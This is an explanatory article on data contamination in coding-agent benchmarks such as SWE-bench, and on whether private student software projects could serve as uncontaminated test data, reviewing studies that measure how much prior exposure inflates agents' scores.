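# Private student software projects as test data for AI coding agents

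## What is data contamination, and what could private student projects protect against?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task in several steps. Researchers and AI companies compare coding agents by giving them the same tasks, mostly taken from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Public projects cost nothing, and other people can repeat the test. But the models behind the agents are also trained on public code, so their training data may already include a task or even its answer. Researchers call this data contamination. To avoid it, some test agents on unpublished code, such as the programs that university students write for their courses.

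A bug in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, shows the problem. Django checked new usernames against a text pattern that accepted names ending in a line break. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced the `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, and published the fix with the rest of Django's code. The bug later became a task in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents that dates from 2023, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints both the title of the bug report and the fix.

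An agent with a 2026 model could solve this task by working out why `$` matches too much and replacing it. It could also reproduce the corrected line from the model's training data, since every later copy of Django contains it. The edit and the score would be the same either way.

Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, define contamination as training a model on the data later used to evaluate it, so that its score may exaggerate what it can do. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

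Comparing a fix's date with a model's training cutoff gives a first indication of the contamination risk. The cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The Django fix is older than SWE-bench, so any model with a cutoff in 2024 or later could have been trained on it. A fix written after the cutoff is safe only for that model, because the next one will have a later cutoff. A fix written before the cutoff may not have been in the training data, but outsiders can rarely check. As Cao and colleagues explain, companies seldom disclose their training data, and processing can alter the data before it is used for training. Even open data can be hard to check because of its size. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, takes up more than 90 terabytes, according to *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026).

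### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* set the format that most later tests of coding agents follow. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. A repository is the folder that holds a software project's files, usually with the full history of changes. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or turn down. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, and also changed the project's test files.

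For each of these, they took the repository as it was just before the change and split the change in two. The edits to the test files became the grading tests, and the other edits became the reference solution, the human-written change known to solve the task. They ran the tests on the old code, first without the reference solution and then with it, and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. For the Django bug, a suitable test would check that the code rejects a name ending in a line break. That test fails on the old code because the pattern accepts the name.

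The agent receives the issue text and the old code, but not the grading tests. Finding the right place to edit is much of the work, because the average SWE-bench codebase has about 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files, excluding tests, and the average reference solution changes only 33 lines. The grader then applies the agent's change and runs the tests that failed before, along with others that already passed and should still pass.

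*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives a compact notation for such a task. It consists of an issue *I*, a repository state *R*, a reference solution *X\** and a set of grading tests *T\**. If *R ∘ X* stands for the repository after a change *X*, then:

- at least one test in *T\** fails on *R* and passes on *R ∘ X\**;
- an agent's change *X* resolves the task if every test in *T\** passes on *R ∘ X*;
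- the resolve rate is the number of tasks that the agent resolves, divided by the number of tasks.

The grader never compares the agent's fix with the reference fix, so the agent can solve the problem in its own way. For the same reason, the results don't show whether the agent remembered a fix or worked it out.

A resolve rate describes a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and limits on steps or cost. The same model may score quite differently with a different scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark in the same format with longer tasks, ran all its models in one scaffold, SWE-agent, and allowed each at most 50 turns.

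### Four things that can leak

The four parts of a task can each enter a model's training data, and the damage differs.

Exposure to the project's code is the mildest form of contamination. A model trained on Django's code can predict roughly where things are, as could a programmer who had worked on it. With a public project, though, it is hard to leak only the old code, because later versions contain the fix. The task text does more harm when it leaks with the reference solution, since on its own it contains only the problem. Some training sets contain both. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a collection that combines code from a public source code archive with issues and pull requests from GitHub. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes training a model on the text of issues paired with the patches that fixed them, using about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of such changes.

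The tests used for grading can also enter training. *SWE-Tester* (2026) describes training models to write tests from issue texts, using developers' own test changes from 2,600 repositories as examples. Knowing the tests helps most when they require something that the task text omits. One Django task in SWE-bench requires a parameter named `edit_only`, but OpenAI points out that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for it. Django's release notes cover the parameter, so a model could learn the required name from a page that contains neither the fix nor the tests.

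*Kimi-Dev* and *SWE-Tester* both report that the developers removed the repositories that appear in a known benchmark. This precaution is sensible, but it protects only benchmarks that already exist and that the developers think of when they assemble the data.

Run-time leakage is a separate problem, in which the agent finds the answer during the test, for example on the web or in the project's change history. An agent with internet access could look up the Django fix even if its model had never been trained on Django code. Whoever runs the test can cut off the web and delete later changes from the history, but cannot remove anything from a model's training. *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well agents write tests for student programs, let the agents use only the files in the repository and barred them from outside documentation. Such rules are necessary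 even for programs that were never published, because the agent can still find the answer if the finished version is in the history it can read.

### Private code and unreleased code

Researchers often call a test set "private", but the word can mean two different things. Private code has never been publicly accessible. Unreleased code is only left out of what the researchers publish with their paper, and it may have been on the web for years.

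SWE-Bench Pro contains both held-out tasks and tasks from private code. Deng and colleagues released 731 of their 1,865 tasks. They withhold another 858 from the public and from model developers as a held-out set, to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the released tasks. No model can have trained on the wording of these held-out tasks, but they come from public repositories, so a model could have trained on the underlying code and the original fixes. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private repositories of startups, which sold their code for this purpose.

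For the public repositories, Deng and colleagues chose only projects under copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expect companies to avoid training on such code, and The Stack v2, a training set that excludes it, offers some support for this. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark built on copyleft projects, says the license makes exposure unlikely but cannot rule it out. The Stack v2 does include code with no license, however, so coursework that a student puts on GitHub without choosing a license could still end up in a similar training set.

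Tabassum and colleagues withhold the source code of the 15 student repositories in *VibeCheck* to protect student privacy and academic integrity. They do not state whether the repositories were ever public, so withholding the code now does not establish whether it was in a model's training data.

### What courses produce, and how much of it is public

The assignment text, which is the task an instructor sets, often with starter code and tests, is frequently public. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 112 university programming projects collected from the course homepages of 30 universities and from public copies on GitHub, each with its handout, skeleton code and the instructor's reference tests. Anyone assembling training data could collect from the same sources. Practice varies, however, and the University of Auckland's *Academic Integrity at the School of Computer Science*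 forbids students from posting an assignment anywhere online because the university holds the copyright.

Universities generally want each student's assignment submissions kept off the public web, since next year's class may get the same task. Auckland allows private GitHub repositories and forbids public ones. The University of Waterloo's *Code sharing guidelines* treat a solution as the joint property of student and instructor, so a student needs the instructor's consent to publish it and can't assume that consent if the course outline doesn't mention it.

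Students do not always comply. Bowdoin College's *Department Collaboration Policy* acknowledges that students often want to show finished work for professional reasons, and that web searches easily find it. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) lists public GitHub repositories that Purdue University instructors check when they suspect copying, and adds that one-off repositories of solutions are not uncommon. A lot of educational code is public in any case. *World of Code* (2020) reports that a search of public projects for words such as "homework" and "syllabus" returned more than a million, including tutorials.

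A student project is a multi-file program that students write for a course, often as a team over a whole semester. The rules on publishing projects are often looser than those on publishing homework solutions. *Academic Integrity*, a course policy at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States, forbids students to publish homework solutions but encourages them to publish the final project. Grand Valley State University says students should not post solutions to assignments that others share or will get later, but unique work is typically fine to post once the instructor agrees.

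Some departments make student projects public. *Experiences and insights from using Github Classroom to support Project-Based Courses* (Nelson and Ponciano, 2021) describes a Brazilian program with about 60 projects a semester, in teams of three to six, some of them for real clients. The staff made the repositories public so that students could connect them to other tools. They also saw the projects as portfolios to show employers. Instructors using GitHub Classroom, a tool for handing out coursework, chose whether each assignment's repositories would be public or private (GitHub, *About group assignments*). GitHub shut the tool down in August 2026 but left the repositories in place (GitHub, 2026).

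A semester-long team project is much closer to real software than a weekly exercise, but it is also the coursework that students have the most reason to make public. Researchers who want private test material therefore have to establish that each project stayed private.

### The case for student projects, and the doubts

The most practical argument for using student projects is access. Deng and colleagues had to approach companies and buy their code, which they cannot share for legal reasons. A university researcher, by contrast, works where students write new programs every semester. Many of these programs have several files and parts that depend on one another, so an agent has to navigate the code. Each project also has a written brief, which helps a grader decide whether a change does what the program is supposed to do.

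The protection such a project gives depends on which parts of the task are private. If only the team and its instructor have ever had the repository, a model cannot have learned the code, or the solution in its history, from the public web. New task texts and tests written by the researchers are equally safe at first. If the researchers reuse the instructor's handout and tests, however, these may already be public on the course homepage. Li and colleagues, who use course material from public sources, withhold the reference solutions from the agent and remove course names from the instructions so that a model is less likely to recognize the source. This can make recall harder, but the material may still be in the training data.

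Student code may make poor test data. Jimenez and colleagues preferred popular repositories because these tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested, and a program that students abandon after grading may be neither. Student projects are also small. Tabassum and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own study and leave open whether their findings would hold for industrial software.

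Shared templates are a less obvious problem. The Brazilian program gives every project course the same basic repository structure, and GitHub Classroom could copy starter code and tests into each team's folder, so part of a private project may be an instructor's public code. If ten teams work from the same brief and one publishes its code, something close to the other nine solutions is on the web. Even a project with no template and no published counterpart may resemble public code, because students tend to build familiar things. One program in *VibeCheck* is an expense tracker, and a model that wasn't trained on it has very probably been trained on others.

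## How much does earlier exposure to public code raise coding agents' scores?

Unpublished code is harder to get than public code, so it matters how much testing on public code distorts the results. The cleanest way to measure this would be to train the same model twice, with and without the test tasks in its training data, and compare the scores. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, so most of the evidence is indirect.

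The evidence is also sparse. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 papers that experimented with language models and appeared at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, between 2023 and 2025. Only 58 of them discussed contamination as a threat to their results, and only three focused on it. The share that discussed it rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

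### Adding test data to training on purpose

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, tested the effect of earlier exposure directly, on a small scale. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, an older code model, meaning they trained it further to decide whether a function contains a security flaw. They split each of three datasets into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For each dataset, one model trained on the training part alone, and five others also trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test examples.

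Evertz and colleagues measured results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses flaws or raises false alarms. Leaking a fifth of the test examples raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

A straight line makes sense if each leaked example improves the score on itself and does little for the others. Suppose that a model scores *s₀* on examples it has never seen and *s₁* on examples from its training data. If a share *p* of the test has leaked, the overall score is

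*s(p) = (1 − p) · s₀ + p · s₁ = s₀ + p · (s₁ − s₀)*

This formula is exact for simple accuracy and only approximate for F1. With *p* = 0.2 and a gain of 0.1, the difference *s₁ − s₀* is about 0.5, so exposure raised scores on the leaked examples by roughly half the scale. Applying the formula to a public benchmark requires knowing how many of the tasks a model has trained on and how much that helps with each.

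The value of 0.5 does not apply to coding agents. CodeT5+ went through its training data ten times, with the correct label on every function. A particular bug fix may appear only a few times in a commercial model's training data, among vast amounts of other text, and an agent has to write working code, which is much harder to memorize than a label.

In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues tested seven other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for signs of exposure. They took 100 functions and 100 commit messages (developers' notes on their changes) from well-known C and C++ projects and gave each model the first half of each one. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This shows that models can't necessarily reproduce code just because it comes from a well-known project, though a model can still benefit from code it can't reproduce.

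### How much test material one training set contains

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) measured the share of tasks in 83 software engineering benchmarks that had leaked into the public training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. A program flagged pairs of similar texts, and experienced programmers then decided which pairs were true duplicates.

On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% in a Java benchmark and 0.7% in a C or C++ benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found no leaked tasks in 17 of the 36 Python benchmarks. But in QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one bug each, every task had leaked because StarCoder's training data included a copy of the whole benchmark. Without QuixBugs, the Python average drops to about 2%.

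SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers checked by hand, was among the more exposed benchmarks, with 53 leaked tasks (10.6%). The true number is probably higher, since the search looked for near copies of the benchmark's own text and could miss fixes in later versions of the projects. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) checked six bug-fixing benchmarks for this kind of exposure. More than 85% of the source repositories appear in The Stack v2, and more than half of the fixes survive in later versions of the code.

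Neither figure shows that any model's score went up. Zhou and colleagues tested for an increase on APPS, a collection of short programming problems. StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. They report this as a 4.9-fold increase, but the gap is only 3.5 percentage points. They found 108 leaked problems in all of APPS, so the model solved fewer than five of them. (Their table gives 108 out of 10,000 as 10.8%, but the correct figure is 1.1%.) The leaked problems may also be easier, since many come from popular practice sites. The model still failed on more than 95% of them, so having a solution in its training data usually did not enable it to produce one.

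### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

For commercial models, researchers have to look for knowledge that a model would be unlikely to have without exposure. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue's text and the repository's name, but no code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that the reference solution changes.

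OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 69% on other SWE-bench tasks, 59% on newer issues from the same projects, and 55% on issues from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. Some issue texts mention file paths, which makes the task trivial. When Liang and colleagues excluded issues with paths or import statements, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the seven other projects.

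General knowledge of a project can be enough to name the right file without knowing the fix. A programmer who knows Django, for example, could read that `UsernameValidator` accepts a line break and guess that the code is in `validators.py`. But such knowledge should help with old and new issues alike, so o3's fall from 76% to 59% on newer issues from the same projects suggests that its higher score partly reflected knowledge of the benchmark's own tasks.

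The fall could have other causes, though. Engineers selected the Verified tasks partly for clear descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. This could account for the seven points between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench. The next ten points could come partly from files that the projects have added or moved since. The fall could also understate the effect of exposure. Most of the "newer" issues date from after the creation of SWE-bench, but not necessarily from after the models' training cutoffs, so o3 may have trained on some of them too.

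Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the idea with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a bug dataset, covering five popular Python projects that are not in SWE-bench Verified. They added issues from two months of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new tasks: 109 from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. The models saw either the issue alone or the issue with a list of the repository's files. Claude 3.5 named the files this often:

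| Tasks | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where Claude 3.5 does more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with memory. Naming all the files is only slightly harder than naming one of them on Verified but much harder on BeetleBox, likely because BeetleBox fixes involve more files. If one correct file is enough, the ratio falls from more than five to 1.7.

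The last column is closest to an agent's real situation, because an agent can always list the files. In that column, Claude 3.5 does slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. So the models seem to have learned an unusual amount about the benchmark, but an agent could find some of that information with a few searches.

Liang and colleagues also ran two tests that measure recall of the solution more directly. In one, they deleted the function that the reference solution changes and asked the model to write it from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also occur in the real function. For Claude 4 Opus, this was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other popular projects. But a bug fix often leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model could score well by recalling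 the old, faulty version.

In the other test, the models saw only the lines just before a change and had to continue the code. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% (o3-mini) to 32% (Claude 4 Opus) of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues ran this test on no other benchmark, and some changes are short enough to guess, so it is hard to say how many of these matches come from memory.

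### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

Faulty tests lower agents' scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. One task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires a function named `get_annotation`, which the task text never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

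The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were the difficult ones. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. An agent relying only on the task text and the code would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Contamination raises agents' scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to find out what they knew. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's username pattern, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django fix from a fragment of the issue title, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library. Because GPT-5 could see the reference solutions and might have leaked them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published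 examples but no count of the contaminated tasks, so the effect on scores is hard to estimate.

The two problems also interact, since exposure can supply a detail that the task text omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In the one that requires the parameter `edit_only`, the model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate Django version that introduced it. If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI shows recall in only one of them, but exposure may also have helped with ordinary tasks, where a correct solution would not reveal it.

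OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 because of faulty tasks rather than prior exposure. About 30% of the tasks were broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. It also guards against run-time leakage, but the public fixes are still older than the models tested.

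### Disguising a familiar project

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much agents gain from earlier exposure to a fix, not just whether they can recite it. They disguised the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified without changing the programs' behavior. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The agents worked in the disguised version, and a program translated their changes back for grading.

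Every model did worse. The table gives resolve rates using the same simple scaffold. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

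Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issues alone lowered scores by at most two points, so the agents were not depending on the benchmark's exact wording. The agents also took more steps, and the two models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix. Like the results on naming files, this indicates that familiarity mostly helps an agent navigate the code. Under a tight limit, such as the 50 turns in SWE-Bench Pro, a longer search could make an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve.

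Chen and colleagues conclude that strong scores on SWE-bench depend partly on familiar surface features. However, names also carry meaning. Someone who had never heard of Django would understand a class for database queries more easily if its name contained "Query" than if it contained "Ledger". Some of the drop in scores may therefore occur because the code is harder for anyone to read.

To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, and they take this as evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty. But the sample may be too small to show an effect. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini resolved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, and chance variation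 could have masked it. The disguise may also fail to remove all the benefit of exposure, since a model could recognize Django's structure under the new names.

Wu and colleagues compared tasks without changing the code. They identified the tasks whose fixes a model had probably trained on, removed them from the published results for SWE-bench Verified, and recalculated the resolve rates. For tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the rates of the ten best submissions fell by more than 20% in relative terms. A rate of 50%, for example, would fall below 40%.

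The remaining tasks are not a random sample. Many count as clean because developers later removed or rewrote the fix, and code that they keep rewriting may be harder to work on. Grouping tasks by estimated time only partly corrects for this. Wu and colleagues also report that the loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to better generalization in newer models. That explanation is plausible, because a model that can solve a task unaided gains less from earlier exposure to the answer.

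### The likely size of the effect

The evidence suggests that earlier exposure raises scores on bug fixes in famous open-source Python projects by several percentage points, and perhaps by ten or more for some models. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct measurement, finding that scores fell by 6 to 14 points. Less readable code may account for part of that loss, and the 14-point figure is for the most exposed tasks.

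Before disguising the repositories, Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each issue to the models piece by piece and judge whether the answers contained details not yet shown. Every model recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the Verified tasks. Applying the formula from the leakage experiment to this figure gives a rough check. If exposure raised the chance of success on those tasks by 30 to 50 percentage points, which is a guess, the overall score would rise by about 5 to 9 points. Weaker forms of recall, such as recalling a file name, were far more common and could raise the score further.

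Some researchers think the effect is small. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, in which Jimenez and colleagues found no link between an issue's date and its difficulty for models. But according to earlier work that Prathifkumar and colleagues cite, 94% of SWE-bench issues are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models, so comparing older issues with newer ones mostly compares exposed tasks with other exposed tasks.

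Earlier exposure to public code seems to raise scores most on tasks that a model can only just manage or that depend on an unstated detail, and less on short, self-contained problems. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on data science tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Pass rates were on average 3.5% lower for questions posted after June 2024, though GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better on the newer questions. But only 96 of the 1,000 tasks were that recent, and recent models may have trained on those questions too.

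These estimates are for particular models on public tasks, and most come from a single benchmark with 12 source projects. They still give a rough idea of how much contamination could contribute to a gap between scores on public and private code. If an agent scores 30 points lower on unpublished projects than on SWE-bench Verified, contamination is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

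## What have tests on student projects and course assignments found?

Researchers use student material to test coding agents in two ways. They can give the agent a program that students have written and a new task to do on it, such as writing tests. Or they can give the agent the assignment and have it write the program. Most published scores come from assignments, which are easier to collect in large numbers but more likely to be on the web.

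The scores are hard to compare because each test uses different tasks and scores them differently. Four of these tests included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, so its results allow a rough comparison between them.

### Writing tests for 15 student programs

In a study that appeared at a workshop in October 2026, Tabassum and colleagues used 15 programs written by students. The programs include web services, full web applications and a browser extension, in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The researchers left out single-file assignments and toy examples.

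Three code editors with built-in agents (Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor) wrote unit tests, which are short pieces of code that each run one part of a program and check the result. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but handled the project differently. Kiro writes a specification before any code, Cursor builds a searchable index of the project, and Antigravity divides the work among several agents. As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote tests without an editor.

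All four systems got the same instruction, with no examples. They went through each program file by file, writing tests, running them and looking at the output before moving on. They could not change the program, and Tabassum and colleagues kept the tests as the systems left them.

A test can run without checking anything useful. One generated test for a program called TravelHeaven was supposed to confirm that approving a nonexistent item causes a "not found" error, but it checked the error code only if an error occurred. If the program wrongly approved the item, there was no error and the test passed.

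To catch such cases, reviewers scored every test file from 0 to 5 on five points:

- **Runnability:** whether the tests are likely to run without import, dependency or configuration errors.
- **Assertion strength:** whether the checks (assertions) verify real behavior.
- **Logic and edge cases:** whether the tests cover normal use, boundary conditions and failures.
- **Isolation and determinism:** whether the tests avoid depending on databases, networks, random numbers or the clock.
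- **Maintainability:** whether the tests are readable and follow the project's conventions.

Tabassum and colleagues also wrote a checklist of expected behaviors for each program before looking at any generated tests. A set of tests earned credit for an item only if at least one test exercised the behavior with a meaningful assertion. The checklist is the closest thing in the study to an answer key, but the results do not include the share of items each system covered. All four systems tested database operations, logins and input validation more often than live updates, notifications or PDF handling.

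The table gives the main results. The mean scores are averages of the 15 project scores.

| | Kiro | Antigravity | Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | 182 | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Individual tests | 2,502 | 659 | 1,291 | 2,848 |
| Mean overall score (of 100) | 82.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 73.8 |
| Best score on a project | 10 times | 2 times | never | 3 times |
| Runnability | 4.41 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
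| Assertion strength | 4.37 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| Logic and edge cases | 4.52 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| Isolation and determinism | 2.78 | 2.95 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| Maintainability | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 1.71 |
| Files with an error that blocks the tests | 36.0% | 75.5% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Files with weak assertions | 62.4% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| Files with missing cases | 82.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

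Tabassum and colleagues conclude that generated tests often run but check too little, and that Kiro does best. (They also write that Cursor had more blocking errors than the baseline, but their own table gives it fewer.)

The figures only loosely support the first conclusion, that the tests "often run". The reviewers reported a blocking error in more than a third of Kiro's files and three quarters of Antigravity's. They read the program and tests but did not run them, so these errors are predictions. Some scores also conflict with the reviewers' own findings. Antigravity had by far the most blocking errors but the second-best score for runnability. Kiro scored 4.52 out of 5 for covering edge cases, although the reviewers listed missing cases in 83% of its files. Their instructions asked them to identify missing cases, and a language model given that instruction will nearly always find some.

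Kiro's error rates are low largely because its files contain fewer tests. Kiro wrote about 14 tests per file and the bare model about 34, so each of the bare model's files had more chances to contain a fault. Per 100 tests, their results are similar, with about 4 blocking errors each, 8 weak assertions for Kiro and 7 for the bare model, and 17 missing cases for Kiro and 18 for the bare model. This count is also biased, because a reviewer may list only a few faults however long the file is. Still, Kiro's clearest advantage is in the overall scores, which depend on who gave them.

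### Reviewers that share a model

Each of the other three systems reviewed each set of tests, and Tabassum and colleagues averaged the scores. No system could review its own tests, which was meant to reduce self-preference. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and reviewed all of the tests, so the model was still judging its own work even though each editor was not.

A simple formula shows how much bias this can remove. Suppose that reviewer *e* gives the tests from system *g* the score

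*score(g, e) = q(g) + b + h(e)*

where *q(g)* is the real quality of the tests, *b* is the model's preference for tests written in its own manner, and *h(e)* is the leniency of that reviewer. If *H* is the sum of all four leniencies, the average of the three reviews is

*q(g) + b + (H − h(g)) / 3*

The full preference *b* remains. If it is the same for all four systems, it may inflate every score, but it doesn't change the ranking. Blind spots have a similar effect, because the model may miss the same edge cases in the review that it missed when it wrote the tests.

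The last term is a side effect of the rule. A strict reviewer lowers every average except its own, so being strict improves a system's rank. This probably does not explain Kiro's lead. Its mean score is 8.8 points above the bare model's, and leniency alone would produce that gap only if the bare model graded about 26 points more generously than Kiro.

Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers shared a model and that no person checked the scores. They treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of how little the editors change the model's judgment, not as evidence that the judgment is correct. The reviewers' stated confidence was not much help either, since its correlation with the overall scores was only 0.21, which could be chance with 60 data points.

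*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) describes a study that gave language models whole homework sets and asked only for code. A compiler and an automatic grader assessed the answers first, and then two experienced teaching assistants went through 50 of them by hand. To check unit tests mechanically, researchers plant small bugs in the program and count how many the tests catch.

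### Choosing code because no model has seen it

*VibeCheck* was not designed to study contamination and provides little evidence about it. All four systems use the same model, so earlier exposure to a program would probably have helped all of them, and there is no set of public projects for comparison. Tabassum and colleagues chose the programs for their size and variety. They call them "student-developed GitHub repositories" and do not claim that they were private or new to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

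It is hard to find an agent test that uses private student projects to ensure that no model has trained on the code, and there may not be one yet. Keeping test code private for similar reasons is not unusual. *IDE-Bench* (2026), which has 80 tasks in eight repositories, keeps seven of the repositories unpublished so that future models cannot memorize the solutions.

The shortage may be partly due to the amount of work needed to turn a finished student program into a task. Someone has to decide what the agent should change, describe the change and write tests that check whether the result is correct. An assignment often comes with much of this, so researchers who want many tasks usually start with assignments.

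### How the choice of assignments lowers scores

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 958 assignments from 108 computer science courses, plus 50 workflows from everyday research and engineering, and ended up with 20 tasks. The paper doesn't say how many of the 20 came from assignments.

To choose among the assignments, the researchers had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attempt every one and assessed the results by hand. They dropped the tasks that were too easy or too difficult to grade consistently, and kept a few that required complex work in several steps. These tasks average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code. An expert would need over 1,000 minutes to complete one, and the researchers spent about 40 hours preparing each.

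As in SWE-bench, an agent has to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that worked before. Feng and colleagues also report the share of required steps each agent completed. The results date from February 2026 and are averages of three runs. Codex is OpenAI's scaffold, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and OpenHands is an open-source one.

| Scaffold and model | Tasks passed | Passed in at least one of three runs | Required steps completed | Nothing broken |
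|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 50.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 47.1% | 71.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 70.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% | 20.0% | 44.1% | 86.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 10.0% | 15.0% | 39.1% | 73.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 11.7% | 15.0% | 41.8% | 70.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-235B | 6.7% | 10.0% | 28.9% | 81.7% |
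| OpenHands, GLM-4.6 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 26.8% | 83.3% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 88.3% |

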